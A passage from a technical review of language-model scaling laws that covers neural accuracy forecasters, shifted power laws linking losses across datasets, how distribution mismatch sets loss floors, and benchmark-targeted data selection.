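Neither team ran the other's exact method. Apple's two-step forecasts used compute instead of N and D, and the paper mentions neither intermediate checkpoints nor an artificial point at zero loss. The OLMo 2 team never tried a formula with a fixed floor and ceiling. The results support a direct law for a developer who has many runs at the target's ratio of tokens to parameters and a target less than ten times larger. They don't show which method would predict better from a ladder that uses 1% of the target's compute. Fitting Apple's law to the 16 ladder models would test this with little compute.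 Apple has released its losses and scores, so the ladder's method could also be tested on Apple's data.

Other comparisons also suggest that the choice of formula matters more than the number of steps. Chen and colleagues' two-step method beat a direct power law with no S-shape, while Xu and colleagues' S-shaped direct curve beat a two-step forecast.

### A forecaster trained on other models' runs

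*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, first released in January 2026, forecasts accuracy with a neural network instead of a fixed formula. The network, NeuNeu, has 19.5 million parameters. The researchers trained it on 144 DataDecide runs, which covered 24 datasets and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Each run included accuracy curves for 66 tasks, for a total of 9,504 curves.

NeuNeu predicts accuracy over the last 80% of a training run from the accuracies in the first 20% and the probabilities the model being trained currently assigns to 256,000 tokens of web text. Its mean absolute error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic law that converts average validation loss to accuracy. The 1.99 is not directly comparable with Apple's 1.96%, which is a relative error, equivalent to 1.5 points, and comes from forecasts for models larger than any in the fit.

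Accuracy history makes forecasting much easier for NeuNeu. If a model scores 52% on a benchmark after a fifth of its training and finishes at 57%, repeating the earlier score as the forecast would miss by 5 points. A logistic law fitted to other models doesn't use that earlier score, so if this model's data makes it unusually good at the benchmark for its loss, the law will underestimate its accuracy throughout the run. The comparison did favor the logistic law in one way, because the researchers used the true future loss as its input, which removed any step 1 error.

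A version of NeuNeu that used only the accuracy history, without any loss information, achieved about 90% of the full model's reduction in error. The token probabilities supplied the rest. LC-PFN, an existing network for extrapolating learning curves in general, also received the first 20% of each run but did only about as well as the logistic law. NeuNeu's training on language model runs must therefore also contribute a good deal.

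The average also depends heavily on MMLU. The paper lists results for nine other benchmarks, which together with MMLU's 57 subjects would make exactly 66. NeuNeu's error was 2.0 points on MMLU (3.6 for the logistic law), 0.5 on HellaSwag (4.0) and 5.3 on BoolQ (6.5).

NeuNeu transferred well to unfamiliar models, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model with a partly different architecture. The logistic law's error on these models was about four times its error on new runs of familiar ones. NeuNeu also gives a range with each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. Apple's paper reports no such ranges for its direct law.

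A developer could use NeuNeu to decide whether to continue a run. When two runs were each a fifth complete, it correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law.

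## Predicting the loss on one dataset from the loss on another

A scaling law applies only to the data its models were trained on, so a developer who changes the data normally has to train a new set of small models. Brandfonbrener and colleagues looked for a way to reuse the old models. They compared one loss with another, using the same models that had shown a similar link between task loss and error across training corpora.

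The 528 models have 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters and took between 2 × 10^17 and 4.84 × 10^19 FLOPs each to train. The researchers trained 88 of them on each of six corpora: FineWeb (web pages), FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus (two mixtures), ProofPile 2 (mathematics and science) and StarCoder (source code). The architecture, tokenizer and training settings were the same throughout. To test extrapolation, they also trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each corpus with 10^21 FLOPs, about 20 times the most compute used for any model in the fits.

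### The shifted power law and its three uses

The losses on two datasets follow a shifted power law:

L₁ = K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the two losses, and E₀ and E₁ are their floors, or irreducible losses. Subtracting the floors leaves the reducible losses, which lie on a straight line with slope κ on logarithmic axes. K sets the line's height.

In train-to-train prediction, L₀ and L₁ are the losses of two models with the same number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), each trained and tested on its own corpus. A separate scaling law for each corpus gives the floors, so only K and κ remain to be fitted.

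For FineWeb-Edu and StarCoder, the published constants are K = 0.63, κ = 1.10, E₀ = 1.97 and E₁ = 0.85. Take a model with 3.3 billion parameters and 10^21 FLOPs, which pays for about 50 billion tokens. The scaling law for FineWeb-Edu predicts a loss of about 2.22 nats per token, so the reducible loss is 0.25. The predicted loss of a matching model trained on StarCoder is

L₁ = 0.63 × 0.25^1.10 + 0.85 = 0.63 × 0.218 + 0.85 = 0.99

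The scaling law fitted to StarCoder's 88 models also gives 0.99. The shifted power law has therefore converted the FineWeb-Edu forecast into a forecast for code without using N or D again.

Train-to-test prediction uses one model and two datasets. The model is trained on dataset 0, and L₁ is its loss on dataset 1, which could be another corpus or the correct answers of a benchmark. The equation keeps its shape but needs a different floor, written E(1|0):

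L₁ = K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E(1|0), where E(1|0) = L₁(f₀*)

Here f₀* is a perfect predictor of dataset 0, the limit of unlimited parameters and data, and E(1|0) is its loss on dataset 1. A perfect predictor of English web pages would assign each possible next word its exact probability on the web, but those probabilities would often be wrong for a Python file. Its loss on Python would therefore be higher than that of a perfect predictor of Python. To estimate E(1|0), Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured the loss on dataset 1 of all 88 models trained on dataset 0, fitted a scaling law to the results and took the loss that the law approaches with unlimited parameters and data.

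*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) later found a similar regularity on benchmarks. Loss on the benchmark answers followed a single curve when plotted against validation loss, across models of different sizes and different strategies for expanding the training data. The benchmarks included GSM8K and HumanEval, on which small models score close to zero.

Test-to-test prediction compares two models trained on different corpora and tested on the same third dataset. The models again have the same N and D, and the floors are E(2|0) and E(2|1). On HellaSwag, the fitted floor is 2.12 nats for models trained on FineWeb-Edu and 2.48 for models trained on StarCoder. If these estimates are right, adding parameters or StarCoder data would never lower the loss of a StarCoder-trained model to 2.12. The floors for FineWeb, SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus are between 2.08 and 2.10.

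These relationships can also be chained. If reducible losses A, B and C satisfy B = K₁A^(κ₁) and C = K₂B^(κ₂), then C is a power law in A with exponent κ₁κ₂. A developer can therefore use one model's training loss on dataset 0 to directly predict another model's test loss after training on dataset 1.

### What K and κ mean

When κ is 1, K is the ratio of the two reducible losses. Across all pairs of corpora, the fitted K for train-to-train prediction ranges from 0.55 to 1.72. Both extremes come from the pair of SmolLM Corpus and ProofPile 2, one for each direction of prediction.

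The exponent κ compares how quickly the two losses fall. It ranges from 0.88 to 1.13, and both extremes come from predicting between StarCoder and SlimPajama, in opposite directions. Reversing a prediction replaces κ with 1/κ, and 1/0.88 is about 1.14, so the two fits nearly agree. When the reducible loss on one corpus falls to a tenth of its value, the reducible loss on the other falls to about a thirteenth if κ is 1.13 and about an eighth if κ is 0.88. Although κ is never far from 1, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that treating the relationship as a straight line made extrapolation substantially worse.

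The exponent varies much more in train-to-test prediction. The slope of the curve is

dL₁/dL₀ = K·κ·(L₀ − E₀)^(κ−1)

With κ above 1, the slope shrinks as the training loss approaches its floor, so each further improvement on dataset 0 helps less on dataset 1. This happened when models trained on corpora with little or no code, such as FineWeb, were tested on StarCoder. Learning more English helps a model predict code at first, perhaps through comments and variable names, but the model learns little about programming from it.

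With κ below 1, the slope grows, so the same improvement in training loss helps more and more. Many benchmarks behave this way. The table applies the published constants for models trained on FineWeb-Edu:

| Training loss | HellaSwag (κ = 1.08) | MMLU-STEM (κ = 0.53) | ARC-Easy (κ = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.08 | 3.80 | 4.80 |
| 2.75 | 2.83 | 3.47 | 4.35 |
| 2.50 | 2.59 | 3.09 | 3.79 |
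| 2.25 | 2.36 | 2.61 | 3.03 |

The first 0.25-nat improvement in training loss lowers the ARC-Easy loss by 0.45 nats, and the last one lowers it by 0.76 nats. On HellaSwag, the gains shrink slightly. The last row lies beyond the runs used in the fit, close to the predicted loss of the 3.3-billion-parameter model.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the knowledge needed for a benchmark like ARC-Easy is in a rare part of the training data that only larger or longer-trained models learn. The increasing returns also appear in the loss, so they are not a side effect of scoring answers as right or wrong.

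### Why the Chinchilla formula had to change

If a shifted power law connects two datasets, it should turn a valid scaling law for one into a valid scaling law for the other. The Chinchilla formula fails this test. Substituting it for L₀ gives

L₁ = K·(A/N^α + B/D^β)^κ + E₁

Unless κ is 1, this is no longer a sum of one term in N and one in D. With κ = 2, for example, expanding the square produces a term that contains both. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore used

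L(N, D) = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β

This formula adds an irreducible loss term to an older one from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. With unlimited data, the reducible loss becomes (A/N)^α, and with unlimited parameters it becomes (B/D)^β, so α and β keep roughly the roles they have in the Chinchilla formula. This formula differs from Chinchilla's when both N and D limit the model.

Now substitute the new formula for L₀, with subscript 0 on its constants:

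L₁ = E₁ + K·((A₀/N)^(α₀/β₀) + B₀/D)^(κβ₀)

The outer exponent is now κβ₀, so β₁ = κβ₀. The exponent on A₀/N hasn't changed, which means that α₁/β₁ must equal α₀/β₀, and so α₁ = κα₀. Moving K inside the brackets multiplies both terms by K^(1/(κβ₀)). The remaining constants are therefore

A₁ = K^(1/(κα₀))·A₀ and B₁ = K^(1/(κβ₀))·B₀

The result has the same form as the original law. K and κ change four of its five constants, and the new floor replaces the fifth.

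Other formulas would also work. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) cites several recent papers that use E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ. Applying a shifted power law to this formula multiplies γ by κ, rescales A and B by the same factor and leaves α and β unchanged. The good fits are therefore evidence against the plain Chinchilla formula when κ differs from 1, but they don't show which formula should replace it.

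### The same best model size for every dataset

The shifted power law implies that, for a fixed compute budget, the same model size is best for both datasets. Because K and κ are positive, a higher L₀ always means a higher L₁, so the possible combinations of N and D rank in the same order on both datasets.

The formula confirms this. Setting D = C/(6N) and minimising the loss gives

N* = (G·C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β) and G = α·A^(α/β)/(β·B)

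The translation multiplies α and β by the same κ, so a does not change. It also multiplies A^(α/β) and B by the same factor, K^(1/(κβ₀)), which cancels in G. A developer who knows the best model size for English web pages would then know it for source code too, if the architecture and training method stayed the same.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues present this very strong conclusion with caution, saying that it holds roughly for their six corpora but may fail for others. Their fits leave some doubt. With the new formula, the exponent a is between 0.50 and 0.52 for every corpus. With the Chinchilla formula, it is 0.50 for the four corpora made up mainly of general text, but 0.46 for ProofPile 2 and 0.45 for StarCoder. A difference of 0.05 would change the ratio between two corpora's best sizes by a factor of 1.4 over a thousandfold increase in compute.

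Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that the best ratio was around 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for every data selection method, with no clear trend as compute grew. But every method selected web pages, which makes similar ratios more likely.

Code seems to be different. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted scaling laws to 117 models trained on code, then trained three more with a larger compute budget of 5.36 × 10^21 FLOPs each:

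| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

The model with 150 tokens per parameter did best, although the usual ratio for general text is 20. The comparison doesn't cleanly test invariance, because the ratio of 20 comes from models trained with a different recipe. But it shows why the shifted power law could fit well and still give the wrong model size. One model is 2.8 times as large as another, but its loss is only 1.2% higher. Loss changes so little near the optimum that small errors in a loss-to-loss curve can hide a large difference in the best model size.

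Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, kept the training recipe fixed and compared losses on different kinds of benchmark answers. At the same compute, larger models had lower loss on questions about factual knowledge, while smaller models trained on more data had lower loss on code. This could not happen if every train-to-test curve had a positive slope, because the model with the lowest training loss would then also have the lowest loss on every test.

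The researchers then varied the share of code and factual text in the training data. At 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, the best model size for a given skill changed by almost 50% between mixtures, and choosing a different validation set changed the estimated best size by more than 30%. The validation set had less effect at larger budgets, but it still changed the estimate by more than 10% at the three largest. Invariance is therefore a useful first guess for similar text corpora but a poor rule for moving between text and code.

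Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give a theoretical reason to expect exceptions. They argue that scaling laws have the same exponents for most datasets, about one-third for both N and D, and that the data mainly affects the coefficients. That would make κ equal to 1, close to the fitted values. But in their theory, the best number of tokens per parameter is the cube of the ratio of the data coefficient to the size coefficient, so a new dataset that raised that ratio by 10% would raise the best number of tokens per parameter by 33%. This number would stay the same across datasets only if each dataset changed both coefficients by the same factor, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

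### A new scaling law from eight runs

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the method on a case where a developer has already trained 88 models on one corpus and wants a scaling law for a second, but can train only eight small models on the second. The developer pairs each new run with an old one that has the same N and D, fits the shifted power law to the eight pairs, and uses it to convert the old scaling law into one for the new corpus.

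The researchers compared this with fitting a new law to the eight runs alone and with fitting one to all 88 runs on the new corpus. They scored each law by its R² on the losses of all 88 models:

| Method | R² across the six corpora |
|---|---|
| Scaling law fitted to all 88 runs | 0.987 to 0.992 |
| Law translated with eight runs | 0.986 to 0.991 |
| Scaling law fitted to eight runs | 0.450 to 0.975 |

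The translated law came within about 0.002 of the full fit on every corpus, averaged over the five possible source corpora. Part of its advantage is that it has only three constants to estimate, compared with five in a new scaling law. Eight runs are too few to estimate the floor E₁ reliably from a separate scaling law, so the researchers fitted it together with K and κ.

The test mostly measures how well a law interpolates between small runs. All 88 models lie within the original range of compute, so a high R² is weak evidence that the law holds for a much larger model. R² can also be high when the errors are large enough to matter. If the 88 losses had a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, an R² of 0.99 would still leave a typical error of 0.04 nats, about twice the error that Gadre and colleagues reported for their large models.

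### Predicting the test loss of a 3.3-billion-parameter model

A second experiment did require extrapolation. In it, a developer has trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu and wants to predict the benchmark loss of the same model trained on another corpus. The developer trains eight small models on the new corpus and fits the relationship between their losses and those of matching FineWeb-Edu models, then uses the large model's loss as the input for the prediction.

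Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried two versions, one using the training loss of the FineWeb-Edu models and the other using those models' loss on the benchmark. They compared both with three baselines: a curve that predicts benchmark loss from compute, a scaling law in N and D, and the assumption that changing the corpus makes no difference. The first two used only the eight runs on the new corpus. The table gives relative errors in the predicted loss, averaged over five new corpora.

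| Benchmark | From training loss | From benchmark loss | From compute | From N and D | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 16.8% | 24.8% |
| MMLU-Humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% | 4.7% | 11.0% |
| MMLU-STEM | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 7.6% | 11.5% |

Predicting from training loss was the most reliable method, with an average error of 5.3% over the four benchmarks. The simple curve from compute had a slightly higher error, 6.6%, but it doesn't need a large model trained on another corpus. ARC-Easy was hard to predict with every method, as it was with the OLMo 2 ladder.

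Test-to-test prediction had an error of 23.1% on MMLU-Humanities, more than twice the error from assuming that the new corpus changed nothing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute this to noise. Benchmark losses fluctuate more than training losses because they come from far less text, and this method uses them as both input and output. Noise in the input also tends to flatten a fitted curve, which causes the largest errors when the curve is extrapolated. On HellaSwag, where the loss is much less noisy, the same method was the best of the five.

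An average over five corpora can't show whether one prediction was very wrong or several were poor. Either way, a developer using this method should prefer training loss as the input unless the benchmark loss is known to be stable.

### Why the floors are the weak point

Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that most failures of their method come from badly estimated floors. No model reaches its floor, so the floor has to be extrapolated. An error in the floor also matters more as models improve. If the floor for FineWeb-Edu were 2.02 instead of 1.97, the reducible loss would fall by 5% at a training loss of 3.0, from 1.03 to 0.98, and by 20% at a training loss of 2.22, from 0.25 to 0.20.

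A low κ makes this worse because the curve is steep near the floor. With K and κ unchanged, that shift of 0.05 would lower the predicted ARC-Easy loss by about 0.22 nats, or 8%, but the HellaSwag loss by only 0.04. The floor for ARC-Easy itself is also doubtful. The fit puts it at 0.07 nats, although the predicted loss of the 3.3-billion-parameter model is still about 2.9. If the true training loss dropped below the estimated E₀, the formula would have no real value because it would raise a negative number to a fractional power.

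These problems are hard to detect from the fit itself. Mlodozeniec and Frei examined the standard fitting method, which starts an optimiser from many points and keeps the best result. They found that very different combinations of floor, coefficients and exponents can fit the small runs almost equally well. In a synthetic example, two curves had fitting errors within 1% of the lowest possible, but at 300 times the largest training compute, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75.

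Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined four published sets of runs, including data from Chinchilla and Llama 3. Among curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's answer, estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread came from the optimiser stopping short of the best fit. To remove this error, they developed a search that divides the possible constants into regions and discards any that provably can't contain a good fit. The search can also report the range of predictions from all nearly optimal curves, which would be more useful to a forecaster than a single floor.

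In two other studies, the data determined the floor only loosely. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimated a shared floor for five model families at 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.352. The floor cannot be above 0.334, because one model had already reached that loss. That model's reducible loss would be 0.017 with the best estimate of the floor and 0.074 with the lowest, more than four times as much. Luo and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same 117 code models. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.22, while a more flexible formula that fitted better gave zero.

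Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, try to predict how the floor changes instead of fitting it again for each dataset. They treat the new dataset as an altered version of the old one and define ρ as the share of useful information that survives the change. Re-encoding text without losing information leaves ρ at 1, and both the floor and the exponents stay the same. If information is lost, their law becomes

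L = A/N^α + (B/D^β)·ρ^(−ν) + E + c·(1 − ρ)^μ

The last term raises the floor, and more data can't remove it. The factor ρ^(−ν) makes learning from data less efficient. With their estimate of ν = 0.19 for language modelling, losing half the information would increase the data term by 14%. Because the size term doesn't change, the best model would be smaller and trained on more data, which again conflicts with invariance.

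Han and colleagues recovered the exponent β to within 3% and used a law fitted to general text to predict how models would scale on electronic health records. Their approach requires describing the new dataset as a degraded version of the old one. That is reasonable for noisy or compressed data, but it is hard to see how to describe English or Python as a degraded version of the other.

Errors in the floor may not explain every failure. Many of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' test-loss curves also fitted poorly at high losses, where a small error in the floor hardly matters. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem on some datasets with other architectures.

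### A linear model with similar behaviour

Nobody has derived the shifted power law for real language models. In an appendix, Brandfonbrener and colleagues examine a much simpler model that researchers had already solved mathematically. Each example has a very large number of features, and the variance of the i-th feature falls as 1/i^(β+1), so a larger β concentrates more of the variance in the first few features. The model is a linear regression, trained on D examples, that predicts a number from N random combinations of the features.

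When N is smaller than D, the loss on new examples is

L = (σ²/2)·Δ/(1 − N/D)

Here σ² sets the scale of the numbers to be predicted, and Δ depends on N and β but not on D. For large N, Δ falls roughly as 1/N^β. The examples contain no noise, so the floor is zero.

If D is much larger than N, the loss is approximately proportional to

1/N^β + 1/(D·N^(β−1))

The second term contains both N and D, unlike any term in the Chinchilla formula. Expanding (1/N + 1/(βD))^β for large D gives the same two terms. The linear model therefore supports Brandfonbrener and colleagues' choice of formula, at least in the special case where α equals β.

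The linear model reproduces the loss-to-loss relationship only in part. For two datasets with different values of β, the ratio of the losses at a given N does not depend on D. As D grows with N fixed, the two losses therefore follow a straight line with slope 1 on logarithmic axes, which corresponds to κ = 1, but the real corpora have other values of κ. If N grows as well, the slope moves towards the ratio of the two datasets' β values, so a single κ can't describe every combination of N and D exactly. The model also doesn't cover train-to-test prediction, because its training and test examples always come from the same distribution.

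The linear model doesn't support exact invariance either. Minimising the loss at fixed compute, approximated by the product N·D, gives N/D = β/(β + 2). The best ratio of examples to parameters is then 5 for a dataset with β = 0.5 and 3 for one with β = 1, so the best model for the second dataset is about 29% larger at the same compute.

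## What shifts the loss-to-loss curve: data complexity and distribution mismatch

A train-to-test curve relates a model's loss on its training distribution (dataset 0) to its loss on another dataset (dataset 1). The curve ends at a floor, E(1|0), which is the loss a perfect predictor of dataset 0 would have on dataset 1. Part of that floor comes from the unpredictability of dataset 1 itself. The rest comes from having learned dataset 0 instead of dataset 1, so it depends on the training data and not on the model.

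Experiments suggest that the rest of the curve also depends mostly on the training data. Changing the corpus shifts it much more than changing the architecture, tokenizer or model size.

### The two parts of the floor

Call the two distributions P0 and P1. A perfect predictor of P0 gives each outcome x the probability P0(x), but in dataset 1 that outcome occurs with probability P1(x). The predictor's average loss on dataset 1 is therefore

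−Σ P1(x)·log P0(x) = H(P1) + KL(P1 || P0)

The entropy of dataset 1, H(P1) = −Σ P1(x)·log P1(x), measures its intrinsic complexity. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P1 || P0) = Σ P1(x)·log(P1(x)/P0(x)), measures the mismatch between the two distributions. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a text contains only the letters A and B, each drawn independently. A model trained on text that is 90% A and 10% B learns those probabilities perfectly. Its loss is −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits on every A and −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits on every B. On a test text that is half A and half B, its average loss is 1.74 bits per letter. Even a predictor that knew the test distribution would have a loss of 1 bit per letter, which is the text's intrinsic complexity. The remaining 0.74 bits are due to the mismatch between the training and test distributions.

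Swapping the two texts gives a different mismatch. A model that has learned even odds has a loss of 1 bit per letter on the 90/10 text. The entropy of that text is 0.47 bits per letter, so the mismatch is 0.53 bits. Similarly, an English-trained model's penalty on code can differ from a code-trained model's penalty on English.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) applied this breakdown to images. It took models trained on YFCC100M, a large collection of photographs, and measured their loss on ImageNet, a different collection. The loss fell with model size along a power law plus a constant, and the paper interpreted the constant as ImageNet's entropy plus its divergence from YFCC100M. A single curve gives only the sum of these two terms, so separating them also requires an estimate of ImageNet's entropy.

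When models trained on two different corpora are evaluated on the same test set, the test set's entropy contributes equally to both loss floors, so the difference between the floors is the difference in mismatch. The fitted floors on HellaSwag's correct endings from the previous section were 2.12 nats for models trained on FineWeb-Edu and 2.48 for models trained on StarCoder. If those fits are right, StarCoder's mismatch with the endings is about 0.36 nats per token larger than FineWeb-Edu's.

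When models are tested on the corpus they were trained on, the loss at which they level off estimates that corpus's entropy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that models trained on a different corpus often level off well above that loss. This happened even between SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus, two broad mixtures that look fairly similar. They conclude that a developer who cares about some kind of text should include it in the training data.

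A high loss floor doesn't necessarily indicate a large mismatch. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) examined fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a new dataset. One dataset, the genome of a house cat, had a high estimated irreducible loss of 2.677. The paper attributes this to the genome having little structure for a model to learn, and compares it to random digits. Each random digit has an entropy of 3.32 bits, but a model only has to learn that all ten digits are equally likely, so it would probably adapt quickly.

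### What the equation leaves out

The equation describes only the end of the curve. It doesn't give K or κ, the constants of the shifted power law that set the curve's height and shape above the floor. Two training corpora could have the same mismatch with a benchmark and still produce different curves, for example if the relevant knowledge is common in one and rare in the other.

A model's test loss can also be below the floor. In the two-letter example, an untrained model that guesses evenly has a loss of 1 bit on the half-and-half text. As it learns the 90/10 text, its training loss falls from 1 bit to 0.47, but its test loss rises from 1 bit to 1.74. A shifted power law with positive K and κ can't describe this curve, because it requires both losses to fall together. On real text they usually do fall together, since even quite different corpora have a lot in common.

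Another assumption is that P0 covers everything in P1. If an outcome never occurs in the training distribution, a perfect predictor gives it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite if that outcome appears in the test data. If a whole context never occurs, P0 doesn't define what should come next. Real models still make a prediction, but it depends on how they generalise, so their architecture could affect the result.

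Finally, fitted floors are uncertain, and a mismatch calculated from two of them inherits the errors of both.

### Changing one part of the training setup at a time

If two architectures both approach a perfect predictor of the same text, their curves should end at the same point, but the equation doesn't determine whether they match before then. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether they do with more than 6,000 checkpoints, including some from models that other developers had published.

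They started from a base model, changed one part of the setup, and trained a new model from scratch. Each version supplied 200 to 800 checkpoints from different model sizes, random seeds and stages of training. If the change had no effect on how the losses relate, the new checkpoints should fall on the base model's curve, even if the new model learned faster or slower. Otherwise, they should form a separate curve.

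The base architecture was Llama, a transformer, which uses all the earlier tokens in its context at each step. The alternative was Mamba, a state-space model, which carries forward a fixed-size summary. The researchers trained both on three corpora: FineWeb-Edu, C4, and a version of The Pile (a mixture of web pages, books, papers and code) without copyrighted text. They measured task loss on nine benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and both ARC tests, and used bits per byte to compare tokenizers.

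Shifted power laws fitted most of the curves well. To measure how far each change moved the curve, the researchers calculated the area between the old and new fits over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte. Dividing the area by 2 gives the average vertical gap:

| Part of the setup | What the researchers varied | Area between curves | Average gap (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile | 0.22 | 0.11 |
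| Architecture | Llama, Mamba | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tokenizer | About 128,000 or 50,000 tokens | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Model size | Depth and width | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Optimizer settings | Learning rate, its schedule, weight decay | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Changing the data moved the curve at least ten times as far as any other change. The curves for size, context length and optimizer settings each differ from the base curve by an area of 0.02, but from one another by only 0.00 to 0.01. The 0.02 could easily come from small differences in how well each curve fits, and may not reflect real effects. The interval used to calculate the areas also includes losses close to zero, which no model can reach on real text, so part of each area comes from extrapolation.

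### Llama and Mamba at the same loss

The researchers also compared individual models in pairs, as this table shows. Each model has about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens, and both models in a pair have exactly the same validation loss on their own corpus. Task losses are listed with Mamba first and Llama second.

| Training data | Validation loss | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU | Average of five benchmarks |
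|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.01 / 3.02 | 5.27 / 5.73 | 2.14 / 2.24 | 3.88 / 4.04 |
| The Pile | 2.75 | 3.23 / 3.26 | 6.07 / 5.96 | 4.51 / 4.46 | 4.70 / 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 2.94 / 2.95 | 6.34 / 6.25 | 5.04 / 5.33 | 4.75 / 4.78 |

Llama's and Mamba's losses on HellaSwag differ by at most 1%. Their average losses are also close when they are trained on The Pile or C4. When they are trained on FineWeb-Edu, however, Llama's average loss is 4% higher than Mamba's, and its loss on ARC-Easy is 9% higher. A slightly smaller pair trained on FineWeb-Edu shows a similar gap in average loss. Architecture therefore has a limited effect on average, but a forecaster who needs the loss on ARC-Easy to within a few percent can't ignore it.

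The effect of the training data depends on the benchmark. The models trained on educational web pages have the lowest losses on ARC-Easy and MMLU, while those trained on C4, a broader sample of the web, have the lowest on HellaSwag. A model's loss on a dataset equals the dataset's entropy plus the divergence between the dataset and the model's predictions. The entropy, which measures the dataset's intrinsic complexity, is the same for every model, so differences between models on the same benchmark must come from the divergence.

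### How far "data determines" holds

The paper's full title says that data "determines" loss-to-loss scaling laws, which is a fair summary of the experiments but too strong as a general rule.

One reason is the limited range of models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained their own models, which had 59 to 420 million parameters, on at most about 8.4 billion tokens. The published models were larger, with up to 20 billion parameters, but nearly all were trained on some version of The Pile, so they add little evidence about other data. Some had too few checkpoints for a fit, and the researchers did not have every combination of data, tokenizer and architecture. None of the models was a mixture-of-experts model.

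How far the curve moves also depends on the size of the change. Replacing educational web pages with The Pile is a large change to the data. Removing duplicate documents from The Pile is a small one, and it moved the curve only slightly. A different change to the model might have moved the curve more than removing duplicates did.

Some published models with 1.7 billion parameters were clearly off the loss-to-loss curves of other models trained on the same data. The published models use tied embeddings, which means that the same matrix turns tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into token predictions at the output. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, whose own models use separate matrices, suggest this difference as the cause. They did not test it, and other differences between the two training setups could also be responsible.

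The optimizer results compare only settings of one optimizer, AdamW, with two learning rates, two schedules and two values of weight decay. Runs with Adam generally failed to converge, so the researchers left them out. They also cite work by others in which gradually deepening a model during training changed how its perplexity translated into accuracy.

Model size may matter too, because Roberts and colleagues found a trade-off between factual knowledge and code. An average over nine benchmarks could hide such a trade-off, particularly when none of them tests programming. The shifted power law also fits some datasets poorly at high losses, which is a concern because many of a forecaster's small models would have losses in that range.

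The researchers plotted every model's loss on FineWeb-Edu text, even if the model was trained on something else. Training data still had a large effect when they used C4 text instead, but changing the validation text can reverse which training corpus looks better at a given loss, as it did on CoQA for the models trained by Gadre and colleagues. The evidence that training data shifts the curve is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular ranking of corpora.

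### Choosing training data that resembles the benchmark

If mismatch raises a model's loss on a benchmark, choosing training data closer to the benchmark should improve the model. Apple's BETR method, described in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (July 2025), chooses data this way.

BETR starts with questions from the benchmarks' training sets, not the test questions. It converts these questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into vectors that represent their meaning. It then ranks the documents by their similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank. A simple classifier learns to predict which documents are in the top 10% and is used to score the whole collection quickly. By default, the researchers trained on the highest-scoring 10% of tokens. They also removed web documents that overlapped with the test questions.

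Matching BETR's average accuracy on ten benchmarks would take 2.1 times as much compute with DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing selection of web text, and 4.7 times as much with the unfiltered collection. BETR improved accuracy on nine of the ten benchmarks.

The benchmarks stayed the same, so their intrinsic complexity did too. The gains are what one would expect from a smaller distribution mismatch, but they don't measure it. The selected documents might also be better written or more informative, which could help on any test. Even the highest-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where the maximum is 1.

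A second version of BETR, which selects documents that resemble 39 other benchmarks, helps separate the two explanations. Models trained on these documents still matched or beat those trained on the existing selections when tested on the original ten benchmarks, so part of the benefit seems to be general. Targeting the ten benchmarks directly gave models the best scores on them but weakened their broader abilities, which suggests that a closer match also matters.

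The best selection depended on compute. At 10^20 FLOPs, models did best with the top 3% of the data. For 10^23 FLOPs, the paper recommends the top 30%, though its largest runs used about 10^22. A narrow selection may help a small model by limiting its training to relevant text, while a larger model can also learn from the more varied text left out. If so, the data with the lowest task loss in small runs may not have the lowest floor.

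### Whether equal loss means equal ability

Equal validation loss does not mathematically guarantee that two models trained on the same data have the same abilities, because validation loss is an average over different kinds of text.

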